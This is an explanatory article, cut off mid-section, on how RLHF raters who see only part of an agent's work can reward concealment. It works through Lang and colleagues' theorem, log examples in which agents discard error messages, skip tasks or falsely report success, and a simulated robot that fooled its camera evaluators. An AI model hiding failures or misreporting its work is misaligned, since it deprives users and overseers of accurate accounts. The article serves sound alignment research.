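# What Raters Cannot See: Hidden Chatbot Actions, Tool Use and the Reliability of Feedback-Based Training

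## What a rater sees of a chatbot's work, and how the rating trains it

A chatbot is a computer program that answers in ordinary language. ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (from Anthropic) and Gemini (from Google) all run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one piece at a time. In their first years, chatbots did little besides write. Now they also search the web, run code, edit files and fill in forms on websites, sometimes for long stretches with nobody watching, and then write a message about what they did.

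Companies train chatbots partly on ratings. A rater judges an output, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. The rater can be a paid annotator, a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, or a piece of software. When chatbots only wrote text, the rater could see the whole product on the screen. A chatbot that also takes actions does much of its work off the screen, so the rating rewards whatever looks good in the part the rater sees.

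Discussions of this problem often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that raters miss things, that models misreport their work, and that models misreport *because* raters miss things. A model could misreport for reasons unrelated to ratings, such as losing track of a long task, and raters could miss a great deal without any model learning to exploit it.

### One request, from search to final message

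Suppose a user types: "find the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 12 March and put it in my spreadsheet."

The model has no fares stored, so it issues a tool call, which is a request that gives an outside program the details it needs. Here the model sends a query to a search engine. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a user's question into one or more targeted queries and may send more specific ones after the first results come back. In OpenAI's example, a researcher's question about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8 becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and later "CHS-114 conference 2025".

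Next the model opens pages. Say it tries five airlines and two of the sites block automated browsers, which OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* warns can happen. Of the remaining three, the lowest fare is 139 euros, without a cabin bag. Another airline quotes its price in Norwegian kroner, so the model converts it with two lines of code, using an exchange rate it never looked up. It adds a row to the spreadsheet. Then, in its final message, the text in which a model tells the user what it did or found, it writes that the cheapest flight costs €139, that it compared the available airlines, and that the fare is now in the spreadsheet.

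The trajectory is the full record of the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the changes to files or accounts. The rater's view is the part of the trajectory that a rater sees, and for this trajectory it differs a lot from rater to rater.

The user sees the final message, the spreadsheet and whatever activity record the product displays. They can click a link to open the fare page. They probably won't notice the two blocked sites unless the model mentions them or they scroll back through the activity record.

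A paid annotator works in a tool designed by someone else, which might show the whole trajectory or only the request and the final message. Either way, the annotator can't log in to the user's spreadsheet and has to rely on a copy or screenshot of it.

An LLM grader, a language model in the rater's role, sees only the text that an engineer puts in its input. It can compare the phrase "the available airlines" with two failed page loads if that input includes the tool results, but otherwise it can only judge the prose. Some developers also choose not to show graders the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts.

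A test script is cruder but in one respect more reliable. It might open the spreadsheet and compare the new row with an answer its programmer already knows, so a wrong fare or an empty row fails every time. But the script doesn't check the final message, and it would pass a model that guessed €139 without visiting any airline's website.

### How a rating changes the model

The standard method for training on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Much of its present form goes back to 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Three processes run side by side. The policy, which is the model being trained to choose actions, produces trajectories by acting. A person watches pairs of short clips from those trajectories and picks the better one, calls a tie, or marks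 the pair as impossible to compare, which removes it from the data. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices, and the policy is trained to maximize the reward model's score.

The link between scores and choices is a short formula. The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip and adds the numbers up. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

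P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals give each clip a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two raises it to about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its numbers until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also built in a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people still make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

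The method is attractive because it takes so little human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took around 900 judgments. These took less than an hour of one evaluator's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated practice. The reward model scored the rest. When the rater has a blind spot, the reward model learns the mistaken preference along with the sound ones and applies it to a large amount of behaviour that no person looked at.

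With chatbots, raters compare pieces of text instead of clips. Suppose a model runs the same searches for two answers to the flight request. In one answer, it writes that it compared the available airlines. In the other, it writes that two sites would not load, so it could compare only three. An annotator who sees only the two messages may well pick the more confident one because it seems more complete. The reward model learns to score such sentences highly, and the next policy update makes them more common.

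Giving the reward model the whole trajectory would not by itself fix this, because the model learns to predict the choices of a rater who saw only the messages. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation formally and gives conditions under which training must go wrong. Whether commercial chatbots have learned their habits this way is an empirical question, and the flight example is not evidence that they have.

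A developer can update the policy using scores from an LLM grader or test script instead of a reward model. This removes the errors a reward model makes in predicting human choices, but the score still depends on what input the grader or script received.

### Not shown, not read, not understood

A rater can miss part of a chatbot's work because the interface doesn't show it. Lang and colleagues give ChatGPT as an example. Users never see the web page content that the model reads, but they can still rate its answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They can judge whether a summary is clear and sounds right, but they can't tell from this view whether it matches the page. An agent's own actions can also hide information from the rater. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and discards the error messages, so the log looks clean even if the installation fails.

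Raters may also not read a record that is on their screen. Lang and colleagues expect this to get worse, since checking a model's entire behaviour takes longer as tasks grow more complex, and they mention logs that run to thousands of lines. The 2017 contractors took an average of three to five seconds per comparison, after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and each clip lasted one to two seconds. A few seconds is long enough to judge a backflip but not to review an hour of browsing, and users are not paid to do that review.

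A rater can also read everything and not understand it. In the flight example, the user might open the two lines of currency code and see nothing odd about the exchange rate. Raters may have had this problem in the 2017 experiments. On the Atari game Qbert, an agent trained on real human feedback never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues guessed that this was because short clips of the game confuse people and are hard to evaluate. OpenAI wrote more generally in its 2017 post that the algorithm performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what correct behaviour looks like.

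These gaps need different remedies, and fixing one can make another worse. Showing raters the complete log includes the missing action, but it also gives them more to read, and they may skip more of it. Paying annotators for an extra hour gives them more time to read but does little for those who can't follow code. LLM graders can process long logs quickly, but their input length is limited, long inputs cost money, and they may still misinterpret the log.

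### What current products display

When ChatGPT searches the web, it puts citations in the answer and sometimes adds a Sources button that opens a list of the cited pages and other relevant links. OpenAI tells users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer. According to OpenAI's web search guide for developers, inline citations show only the most relevant references, but a separate field gives developers every address the model consulted, which is often a longer list. Developers can also see whether the model searched, opened a page or looked for text within a page, and they can usually see the search queries.

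Even the complete list gives only addresses, and a user who follows one sees the current page, which may differ from the text the model received. OpenAI's tool has a setting that restricts it to stored copies. The trade press has also reported smaller omissions. According to Search Engine Land, ChatGPT's network traffic contains labels for the search supplier behind each result, but the citation cards users see leave them out. One tester ran 1,000 prompts up to ten times each and found that the main supplier changed between runs for 11.6% of them. When it changed, the pages retrieved overlapped much less. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* describes a variant of the interface that moves the sources behind a three-dot menu. A rater in a hurry may not make the extra click or two to see them.

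Users have been shown more detail for longer tasks. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use a command line on a remote computer. Users could switch between a view of its chain of thought and actions and a view of its virtual desktop, according to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of such products. Screenshots and browsing history stayed in the conversation until the user deleted them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page. The compliance logs that OpenAI supplied to company administrators listed the conversations but left out the individual actions, the requests to apps and the chain of thought, so an employer's auditor relying on them could not inspect the steps that the user could see.

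OpenAI has since withdrawn that product in favour of ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* presents as an agent for longer, multi-step tasks and finished deliverables. OpenAI's examples of what its cloud browser can do include finding flights, as well as reconciling invoices and updating the records in accounting software. The user can follow progress in the conversation, and the agent is designed to ask for confirmation before it makes a payment or takes another step that is hard to undo. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, when a website offers its own tools to the agent, the conversation shows the tool activity in the order it occurs.

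OpenAI also advertises that a cloud task continues after the user leaves the conversation or switches off the phone, and that some tasks start on a schedule or when a new email arrives. Other browsers make watching easier. The one inside OpenAI's desktop app lets the user follow and annotate the page, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Claude Cowork, a comparable agent from Anthropic, opens a browser in a panel beside the task, where the user can watch Claude click and type.

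These products show users more of the chatbot's actions than Lang and colleagues' description of ChatGPT suggests. When someone delegates a task and comes back to a finished spreadsheet, the bigger problem now is probably that they don't read the record of those actions. What the tools returned is harder to recover than the list of actions.

Outsiders cannot easily establish how far this holds across the industry. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, with 45 fields for each. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields, including 135 of the 240 related to safety. They used documentation, websites and demos, and asked developers for corrections, but ran no experiments on the agents. The index therefore records what companies disclose about their displays, not how accurately those displays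 reflect the underlying work.

### Where the ratings go

All three of the large companies can use a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating in training. OpenAI may train on individual users' chats unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for training on what OpenAI calls full environments, and the ordinary ChatGPT privacy switch does not affect that setting.

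According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a consumer clicks thumbs up or down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Its parallel page for commercial customers says the same about ratings, although Anthropic does not otherwise train on their data by default. Both pages say the stored feedback excludes raw content from connectors, which link to outside services such as Google Drive, unless somebody copied that content into the chat.

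Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, when a user who has turned off activity saving sends feedback, Google also receives the last 24 hours of their chats and any content in them, including data from connected apps. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google uses it to develop its machine-learning systems.

So the same click can give different companies quite different evidence. If the spreadsheet in the flight example sat behind a connector, Anthropic's copy would include the model's statement that it had added the fare, but probably not the raw spreadsheet data needed to check it. That protects the user's files, but it leaves anyone who later audits the rating with less information than the user had at the time. Google's copy could show whether the model added the fare, but it would also give reviewers a day's chats.

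All of this concerns permission and shows little about how much user ratings count in training today's models, compared with feedback from paid annotators, LLM graders and scripts. OpenAI's page on training does not explain how a thumbs-down is used.

Google is the most specific about paid reviewers. They read a subset of chats, assess whether responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Google separately collects information about the steps its systems take, including the model's "thinking steps", but does not specify in its account of human review whether reviewers get those steps along with the chat. A reviewer would need them to judge whether a claim such as "I compared the available airlines" is accurate. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI allowed a limited number of staff and outside service providers to view users' content,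 including screenshots, for purposes such as improving the model, so a reviewer can see more than the final message. These customer help pages do not establish what instructions annotators work from, what input an LLM grader gets, or what a company's test scripts check.

### The robot hand

The best-known early case of a rater misled by a partial view involves a simulated robot rather than a chatbot. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray described it in June 2017, in the OpenAI post that introduced the backflip. The robot was supposed to learn to grasp objects, and human evaluators judged its behaviour through a camera. It ended up placing its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

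The robot could "trick the evaluators", as OpenAI put it, without planning to. Evaluators preferred clips that looked like grasping, the reward model learned to predict that preference, and training favoured movements that looked like grasping on camera. Putting the hand between the camera and the object was enough. A flat image gave the evaluators little to judge depth by, and nothing in OpenAI's post suggests that they lacked effort or knowledge.

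The post covers the case in a few sentences and one animation, and gives no count of how often the behaviour appeared. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy for the evaluators to estimate.

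## Theory: what training rewards when the rater sees only part

The robot hand example shows that training can favour behaviour that only looks right, but not when this has to happen or how much depends on what evaluators assume about what is off camera. Lang and colleagues studied both questions in a simplified model of RLHF, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024.

Lang and colleagues started from a result about raters who see everything. In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues proved that if such raters choose between trajectories according to the exponential formula that Christiano and colleagues used, then unlimited choices reveal how good every trajectory is, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Lang and colleagues kept nearly all of this set-up, including stable preferences and unlimited comparisons, but their raters see only part of what happened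 and have to guess the rest.

### Two packages and a log file

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent has to install a driver for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. The driver always installs successfully, while CUDA installs with probability p. After installing the driver, the agent can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or run the same command with "2>/dev/null" added, which discards error messages. The rater reads only the log, where a successful installation adds a line either way. A failed installation leaves an error message under normal logging and nothing if errors are discarded.

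The model describes this with a few ingredients. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including facts that no log records, and a trajectory is a sequence of states. Each state has a reward, which measures how good it is by the rater's own standards. Here an installed driver is worth 1, a working CUDA 10, and a failed CUDA installation −5. A failure with the error hidden is worth −5 − r, where r is the rater's extra dislike of concealment. The true return G of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. (The general model can give later states less weight, but this example does not.)

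Because installations can fail by chance, the same policy can produce different trajectories on different runs. Its true value, J, is the average of G over those runs. A developer wants training to maximize J.

An observation function maps each state to what the rater sees, and different trajectories can produce the same view. A log that confirms the driver installation but doesn't mention CUDA could mean that the agent stopped there, or that it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure. The rater's belief, B, assigns a probability to each possible trajectory given the view. In this example, B is determined by one number, p_H, the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. B can be any set of probabilities, accurate or not.

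The rater then judges a view by the return it would have on average under that belief:

G_obs(trajectory) = sum over possible trajectories of B(possible trajectory, given the view) × G(possible trajectory)

G_obs is the return as it looks to the rater, and J_obs is its average over a policy's runs. With r = 1 and a suspicion of 50%, the possible outcomes after the driver installation look like this:

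| What happened | What the log shows | True return G | Apparent return G_obs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped | Driver installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Driver installed | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installed | Driver installed, CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |

The first two rows share a log, so they have to share an apparent return, which is halfway between 1 and −5.

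### Why unlimited ratings lead to J_obs

In the model, the 2017 formula gives the probability that a rater prefers one view to another, based on their apparent returns. Lang and colleagues' version multiplies the difference in returns by β, which measures how consistently raters pick the option they think is better. The figures here use β = 1, which gives the original formula. Suppose raters compare a hidden failure, whose apparent return is −2, with a logged failure, whose apparent return is −4. They prefer the hidden failure about 88% of the time. If they could see the whole state, the returns would be −5 and −4, and they would prefer the hidden failure only about 27% of the time.

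The formula can also be inverted. Given enough choices, a developer can measure the 88% and take the logarithm of the odds to recover the two-point difference. Comparing every trajectory with one fixed reference in this way recovers G_obs for all of them, up to a constant. Standard RLHF does not account for what the rater saw, so the reward model learns to score a hidden failure two points higher, as if the difference were real. Training then searches for the policy with the highest average score, which is the one with the highest J_obs.

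This derivation relies on two conditions that may not hold in real training. First, the rater's view has to be a fixed function of the state. A rater who reads line 4,000 of a log on some days and skips it on others has a random view, and Lang and colleagues note that their argument fails for random views. Second, the reward model has to be able to represent G_obs, which Lang and colleagues assume it can. A reward model of the 2017 kind adds up one number per moment, but G_obs is not always such a sum, because the rater's guess about one moment can depend on what the log showed at another.

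### When hiding the error pays

Keep r = 1 and p_H = 50%, and let CUDA install successfully half the time. The three policies then compare as follows:

| Policy after installing the driver | True value J | Apparent value J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and discard errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The rater would be best served by normal logging. Training picks the policy that discards errors.

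To find where the choice flips, it is enough to look at failures, since the two installation commands do equally well when CUDA installs. A logged failure has an apparent return of −4. A hidden failure has an apparent return of 1 − p_H × (5 + r). Hiding therefore pays whenever

p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so a rater has to be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure before training favours honest logging. The installer's reliability doesn't affect the threshold, because the chance of success cancels out of the calculation. The threshold falls if the rater dislikes concealment more, to one half at r = 5 and one fifth at r = 20.

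Lang and colleagues checked this with a simulated rater. They trained a reward model on the rater's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of the eight possible trajectories, computed the best policy for that reward model, and repeated this for a range of penalties and suspicions. The learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. Because the simulated rater follows the theory's own rules, this result confirms the algebra but is not evidence about how people rate. Other researchers have tested people in separate experiments.

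### Two errors and a theorem

A rater can overestimate or underestimate a trajectory. The overestimation error is G_obs − G when the trajectory looks better than it is, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs when it looks worse than it is, and zero otherwise. A policy's average overestimation and underestimation are the means of these errors over its runs. For the policy that discards errors, the rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, and half the runs end in one, so the average overestimation is 1.5 points.

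Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing a policy with a reference policy that has the highest possible J.

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation is higher than the reference policy's and its J_obs is higher too.
- It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation is lower than the reference policy's and its J is lower too.

Overjustification corrects a rater who thinks too little of the work, but it can take time away from more useful things. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to plan.

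The main result is Theorem 4.5. Assume that the rater's view is a fixed function of the state. Let π* be a policy that maximizes J but not J_obs, and let π_obs be a policy that maximizes J_obs but not J. Then, relative to π*, π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

The proof takes a few lines. For any single trajectory, overestimation minus underestimation equals G_obs − G, because at most one of the errors is above zero and it has the size of the gap. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

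J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs, because π_obs maximizes J_obs and π* does not. It also lowers J, because π* maximizes J and π_obs does not. The left side of the equation therefore increases, and the right side can increase only if average overestimation goes up or average underestimation goes down. If overestimation goes up, that increase and the rise in J_obs together meet the definition of deceptive inflation. If underestimation goes down, that decrease and the fall in J together meet the definition of overjustification.

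The equation also requires the increase in overestimation plus the decrease in underestimation to equal the gain in apparent value plus the loss in true value. In the CUDA example, switching from normal logging to discarding errors raises J_obs by 1 point and lowers J by half a point, so the rater's average overestimation rises by 1.5 points. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) states that a worse policy can appear optimal only if the evaluation error has shifted in its favour by at least the loss in true return.

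The theorem needs the conditions about what each policy fails to maximize because they exclude ties on J_obs, where its conclusion can fail. If the rater's suspicion is exactly 5/6, for example, normal logging and discarding errors tie on J_obs, so training might settle on either. If it settles on discarding errors, the rater overestimates the work more than under normal logging. But this isn't deceptive inflation, because J_obs has not risen, and it isn't overjustification, because underestimation is zero under both policies.

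Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the trained policy looks better than it is but is still the best one available, so overestimation alone does not show that a better policy was available. In another of their cases, the trained policy looks worse than it is, but training missed a better one because raters could not tell the better policy's results from disastrous ones.

### When the rater is too suspicious

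So far more suspicion has been the cure. Now suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time. Attempting it is a bad bet, and the best policy is to install the driver and stop, for a true value of 1. (Attempting CUDA is worthwhile only when p is above one third.)

When the rater's suspicion is 90%, stopping has an apparent value of −4.4, because the rater takes the silent log for a hidden failure. Attempting the installation with normal logging has a true and apparent value of −2.5, and discarding errors has an apparent value of about −2.9. Training therefore selects the logged attempt, which shows the rater that the agent hid nothing but usually fails and leaves the rater 3.5 points worse off than stopping would. This is overjustification, since average underestimation falls from 5.4 to zero while the work gets worse.

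A more trusting rater does not help, because below the 5/6 threshold training again rewards discarding errors. No level of suspicion makes stopping the most rewarded option. Stopping always produces the silent log, while attempting CUDA with errors discarded produces the same log if the attempt fails and a visible success if it works. The rater therefore scores the secret attempt higher on average, however unlikely it is to succeed and however much damage a hidden failure does.

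Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, discussed overjustification with Filan (2024) in the AI safety podcast episode *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. He agreed that it is a loss people accept for being cautious, because they won't simply trust the agent, and he did not regard it as a new danger. He also saw hope in it, since the same training that gives an agent a reason to mislead raters about bad work gives it a reason to inform them about good work.

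### The verbose log

In the second example, the log can omit a success rather than a failure. The agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves no trace. The agent can add a "verbose" flag that makes the success visible, but this also produces a long printout that the rater would prefer not to read.

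Lang and colleagues' formulas imply a reward of 5 for a quiet success, 5 − r for a verbose one and −1 for a failure. With even odds of success and r = 1, the default installation has a true value of 2, the verbose one 1.5, and skipping NumPy 0, leaving Python out of the count. Let p_D be the rater's belief, on seeing nothing about NumPy, that the agent installed it quietly. The threshold is

p_D = (p × (6 − r) − 1) / 5

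or 0.3 with these numbers. If the rater's trust is above 0.3, training teaches the agent to skip NumPy. A rater with a trust of 0.9 gives it 4.5 points for doing nothing. Below 0.3, training teaches it to install with the verbose flag. The default installation, which the rater actually wants, never wins. When it succeeds it looks the same as skipping, and when it fails the error shows.

In this example, at a trust of 0.9, skipping NumPy counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification under Lang and colleagues' results. If an agent installs NumPy quietly, raters underestimate it by 0.25 points on average, because they aren't certain it did the work. They can't underestimate an agent that skips the work, and J has fallen, so skipping meets both parts of the definition of overjustification. That fits poorly with the name and with the example of the PhD student. The two error measures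 probably describe what has happened better than the labels do.

The simulated rater matched the predicted threshold here too, except in four settings where the agent used the verbose flag although theory predicted skipping. This may be because the reward model stored one number per state, and no such set of numbers can reproduce G_obs in this example. Trajectories in which NumPy visibly fails imply one value for installing Python, while trajectories that end silently imply a higher one, because the rater adds credit for a library that might be installed.

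### What "deceptive" means here

Lang and colleagues based their definition on one from Peter Park and colleagues, who define deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Lang and colleagues use higher overestimation to represent the false belief and higher J_obs to represent what is pursued. Their definition does not require intent. Emmons told Filan that the authors wanted it to cover behaviour learned by trial and error, without claiming that the agent can model what a person thinks.

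As a result, whether a policy counts as deceptive depends partly on how gullible the rater is. Emmons and Filan discussed a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of someone who, for some reason, then believes that it has cleaned the whole house. Most people would not call the robot's action deceptive. Emmons answered that the label makes most sense for behaviour that training has selected. If opening the door earned a thumbs-up because of the mistaken belief, RLHF would train the robot to do it more often.

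The choice of reference policy matters as well. If the reference is the best possible policy, it might keep people so well informed that a trained agent could count as deceptive just for explaining less. Emmons said the authors considered letting readers choose any reference policy, but decided against it because the choice changes the meaning of the definition so much. He also believed, without having checked, that the theorem would fail for an arbitrary reference.

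The proof requires only that one policy have a higher J_obs and a lower J than another, and Lang and colleagues state that step as a separate lemma about any two policies. With an arbitrary reference, the trained policy isn't guaranteed to have the lower J. But someone who can measure both quantities can check whether the lemma applies. If a chatbot's ratings rose over a round of training while its real performance fell, raters must be overestimating it more than before, or underestimating it less. If both rose, the lemma doesn't apply, and the raters' errors could have changed in either direction.

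### Direct preference optimization and other methods

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making preferred outputs more likely relative to rejected ones. Removing the reward model, where the mistaken preference was stored, doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because the policy still learns from the raters' comparisons.

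DPO doesn't avoid this problem, because the mistake is already in the raters' comparisons. DPO is a special case of inverse preference learning. Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh proved in 2023 that this method converges on a policy that maximizes an implicit reward, which nobody writes down but which matches the raters' choices as closely as possible. If the raters judged from a partial view, the return that matches their choices is G_obs, so the policy maximizes J_obs and Theorem 4.5 applies as before.

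Emmons suspected that the trade-off also applies to any process that maximizes how good people believe the outcome to be, although he wanted to check the mathematics. Filan pointed out that the agent needn't be optimizing anything, since a company that tests several systems and ships the one that looks best is also selecting for J_obs. The lemma supports both points because it doesn't depend on how either policy was produced. One could apply the same accounting to an LLM grader by treating its scores as the apparent returns, provided they are on the same scale as the true returns.

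This analysis describes the policy that training would reach with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. Real training stops well before that point, and Emmons said he and his co-authors had not analyzed how a learning process reaches that policy or what the imperfect policies along the way are like.

### Raters who reason badly, or too well

The raters in the model calculate an exact average over everything that could have happened. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't do this. They expect real raters in a complex environment to form beliefs about a few relevant features rather than whole sequences of states. They call their choice formula an optimistic assumption and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in the model.

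Lang and colleagues describe a case with three actions in which no rule raters could use for choosing would make training favour the best action. The first action leads to a plainly visible result, and the second always leads to a result that looks different. The third is the best action. Its result usually looks the same as the second's, but occasionally it ends in the first's visible result. Raters who favour the look of the second action's result will train the agent to take the second action, because it produces that look every time, while raters who favour the look of the first's result will train it to take the first. At best, raters can make training reward all three equally.

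The partial view can also represent limits on attention or understanding. Emmons gave the example of a chess program that examines ten times as many positions as its opponent and so, in a sense, sees facts that the opponent can't. He added that the paper proves nothing precise about this. A rater who never opens the activity record fits the model well, because the record is missing from what that rater sees. A rater who misreads code fits less well, because that rater sees the code but forms a wrong belief about it.

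A partial view can't mislead a rater who knows exactly which policy produced the log, knows how often each step fails, and reasons perfectly. If this rater is told that the agent always discards errors, they read a silent log as a certain failure and score it −5. With even odds of success, the average score is 3, which is the policy's true value. If they are told instead that the agent always stops after the driver, they give the same log 1 point, which is also correct. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for any such rater. The rater could even work out the policy's average score from what they know about it, without reading the log.

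They describe these assumptions as unrealistic, and the example suggests why. The correct score for a silent log depends on which policy wrote it, and the policy changes with every update. If half the silent logs in a batch conceal failures, a rater who gives each a 50% chance of concealing one is right on average, but that suspicion is low enough for training to favour concealment. As concealment spreads, an accurate rater grows more suspicious until honest logging earns a higher score. Hidden failures then disappear, along with the evidence that kept the rater suspicious.

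Filan put a similar circular problem to Emmons. A rater who thinks deception is 80% likely gets an agent that overjustifies, and a rater who thinks it is 1% likely gets one that deceives. Emmons said the authors had considered choosing the rater's belief for the behaviour it would produce. In the CUDA example with even odds of success, a rater who holds to a suspicion of 90% does get honest logging, but the suspicion is then unfounded because the agent never hides anything. With the 10% chance of success used above, no fixed suspicion works. Changing the learning algorithm to account for the rater's belief is a separate idea with its own mathematics.

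### The agent's own account

For chatbots, the model's most important assumption is that the rater's observations depend only on the state of the environment. Under this assumption, the agent can make a log less informative, but it can't write to the rater. A chatbot's rater, however, mostly reads the final message, which the chatbot wrote. Lang and colleagues mention this case but leave it out of their analysis. Their example is an AI system that manages someone's assets and assures them that the value is rising when it isn't.

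The theorem can accommodate messages from the agent if the text on the screen counts as part of the state, or if the rater's view depends on the whole trajectory, including actions, as it does in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. The proof's central equation holds either way. But the belief B must then account for how much raters trust what the agent writes, which the installation examples don't address.

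Their numbers can be roughly extended to a case where the rater reads a one-line message from the agent instead of the log. After a failure, the agent can admit it, for a return of −4, or claim that CUDA is installed, for a true return of −5. After a success, it makes the same claim truthfully, for a return of 11. If the rater believes such claims with probability t, a claim has an apparent return of 11t − 5(1 − t), or 16t − 5. A false claim therefore has a higher apparent return than an admission when t is above 1/16.

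So a rater who believes only one claim in ten would still train the agent to make false ones. Accurate trust doesn't prevent this either. If the agent claims success every time and CUDA installs half the time, the accurate level of trust is one half, which is eight times the threshold.

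## Theory: whether the learning algorithm can correct for what the rater missed

In the installation examples, a rater reads a log that doesn't show what happened, guesses, and rates the guess. Standard RLHF then treats that rating as a rating of what really happened. A developer who knew what the rater saw and believed could instead treat it as a rating of the guess. Lang and colleagues worked out how much this would correct for what the rater missed, again assuming unlimited comparisons and a rater who follows the choice formula.

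The change to training is small. Before predicting a rater's choice, the corrected version averages the reward model's totals over everything the rater thinks could have happened. If the log is silent and the rater sees a 50% chance of a hidden failure, the totals for stopping and for hiding a failure get equal weight. Once the reward model fits the choices, the developer drops the averaging and trains the policy on the totals for what really happened.

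### What unlimited ratings can settle

Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Adding up the rewards along each trajectory gives the list of returns, G = ΓR, where Γ is the adding step. Averaging the returns under the rater's beliefs gives the list BG, which has one apparent return for each view, where B is the averaging step. The rater's choices depend only on the differences between entries in BG.

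Now suppose that another return function, G̃, also predicts every choice correctly. Theorem 5.2 states that this happens exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

The constant c is harmless, as it was for raters who see everything. G′ must lie in ker B, the kernel of B, which means that it averages to zero under the rater's beliefs at every view. If it raises the return of one explanation of a log, it must therefore lower the return of another. G′ must also lie in im Γ, the image of Γ, which means that some assignment of rewards to states produces it. Lang and colleagues call the intersection of ker B and im Γ the ambiguity. If this intersection contains only zero, the ratings determine the return function as fully as they would if the rater saw everything.

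The proof is short. Two return functions predict the same choices only if their apparent returns differ by a constant, so B must map the difference between the functions, minus that constant, to zero. Both functions also come from rewards on states, so their difference does too.

More ratings of the same kind can't reduce the ambiguity, because all the return functions that remain possible predict the same ratings. A developer has to add another assumption or other evidence. Omitted information matters more than noise. If a rater's view is a noisy version of the full state that loses no information on average, and the rater reasons correctly from a prior that rules nothing out, then the rater's choices determine the return function. This holds even if the developer doesn't know what the rater saw each time.

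### Why the hidden error stays ambiguous

Lang and colleagues find that the problem in the CUDA example comes from successful installs rather than failed ones. When CUDA installs, the log looks the same whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success.

Suppose that when the log shows a success, the rater thinks normal logging and discarded errors are equally likely. A working CUDA is actually worth 10 either way, but a reward model could give −10 to a success with normal logging and 30 to a success with errors discarded. The average is still 10, so the model predicts every choice the rater makes. But with even odds of success and the earlier penalty of r = 1, it assigns 13 to the policy that discards errors and −6.5 to the policy with normal logging. Training on this reward model would teach the agent to hide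 errors, even though the developer has modelled the rater's beliefs correctly.

A similar swap is possible with the silent log. At a suspicion of 50%, the true returns of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure average −2. Swapping the two returns gives the same average, and rewards on states can produce the swapped returns without changing any other rating. The swap works because Lang and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the rater is equally suspicious of a second log, the completely empty one left by an agent that never installed the driver. If the rater were 50% suspicious of one log and 80% suspicious of the other, the swapped returns would no longer fit both ratings. Ratings can therefore reveal more when the rater's suspicion varies, provided the developer knows how it varies.

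### Why the verbose log does not

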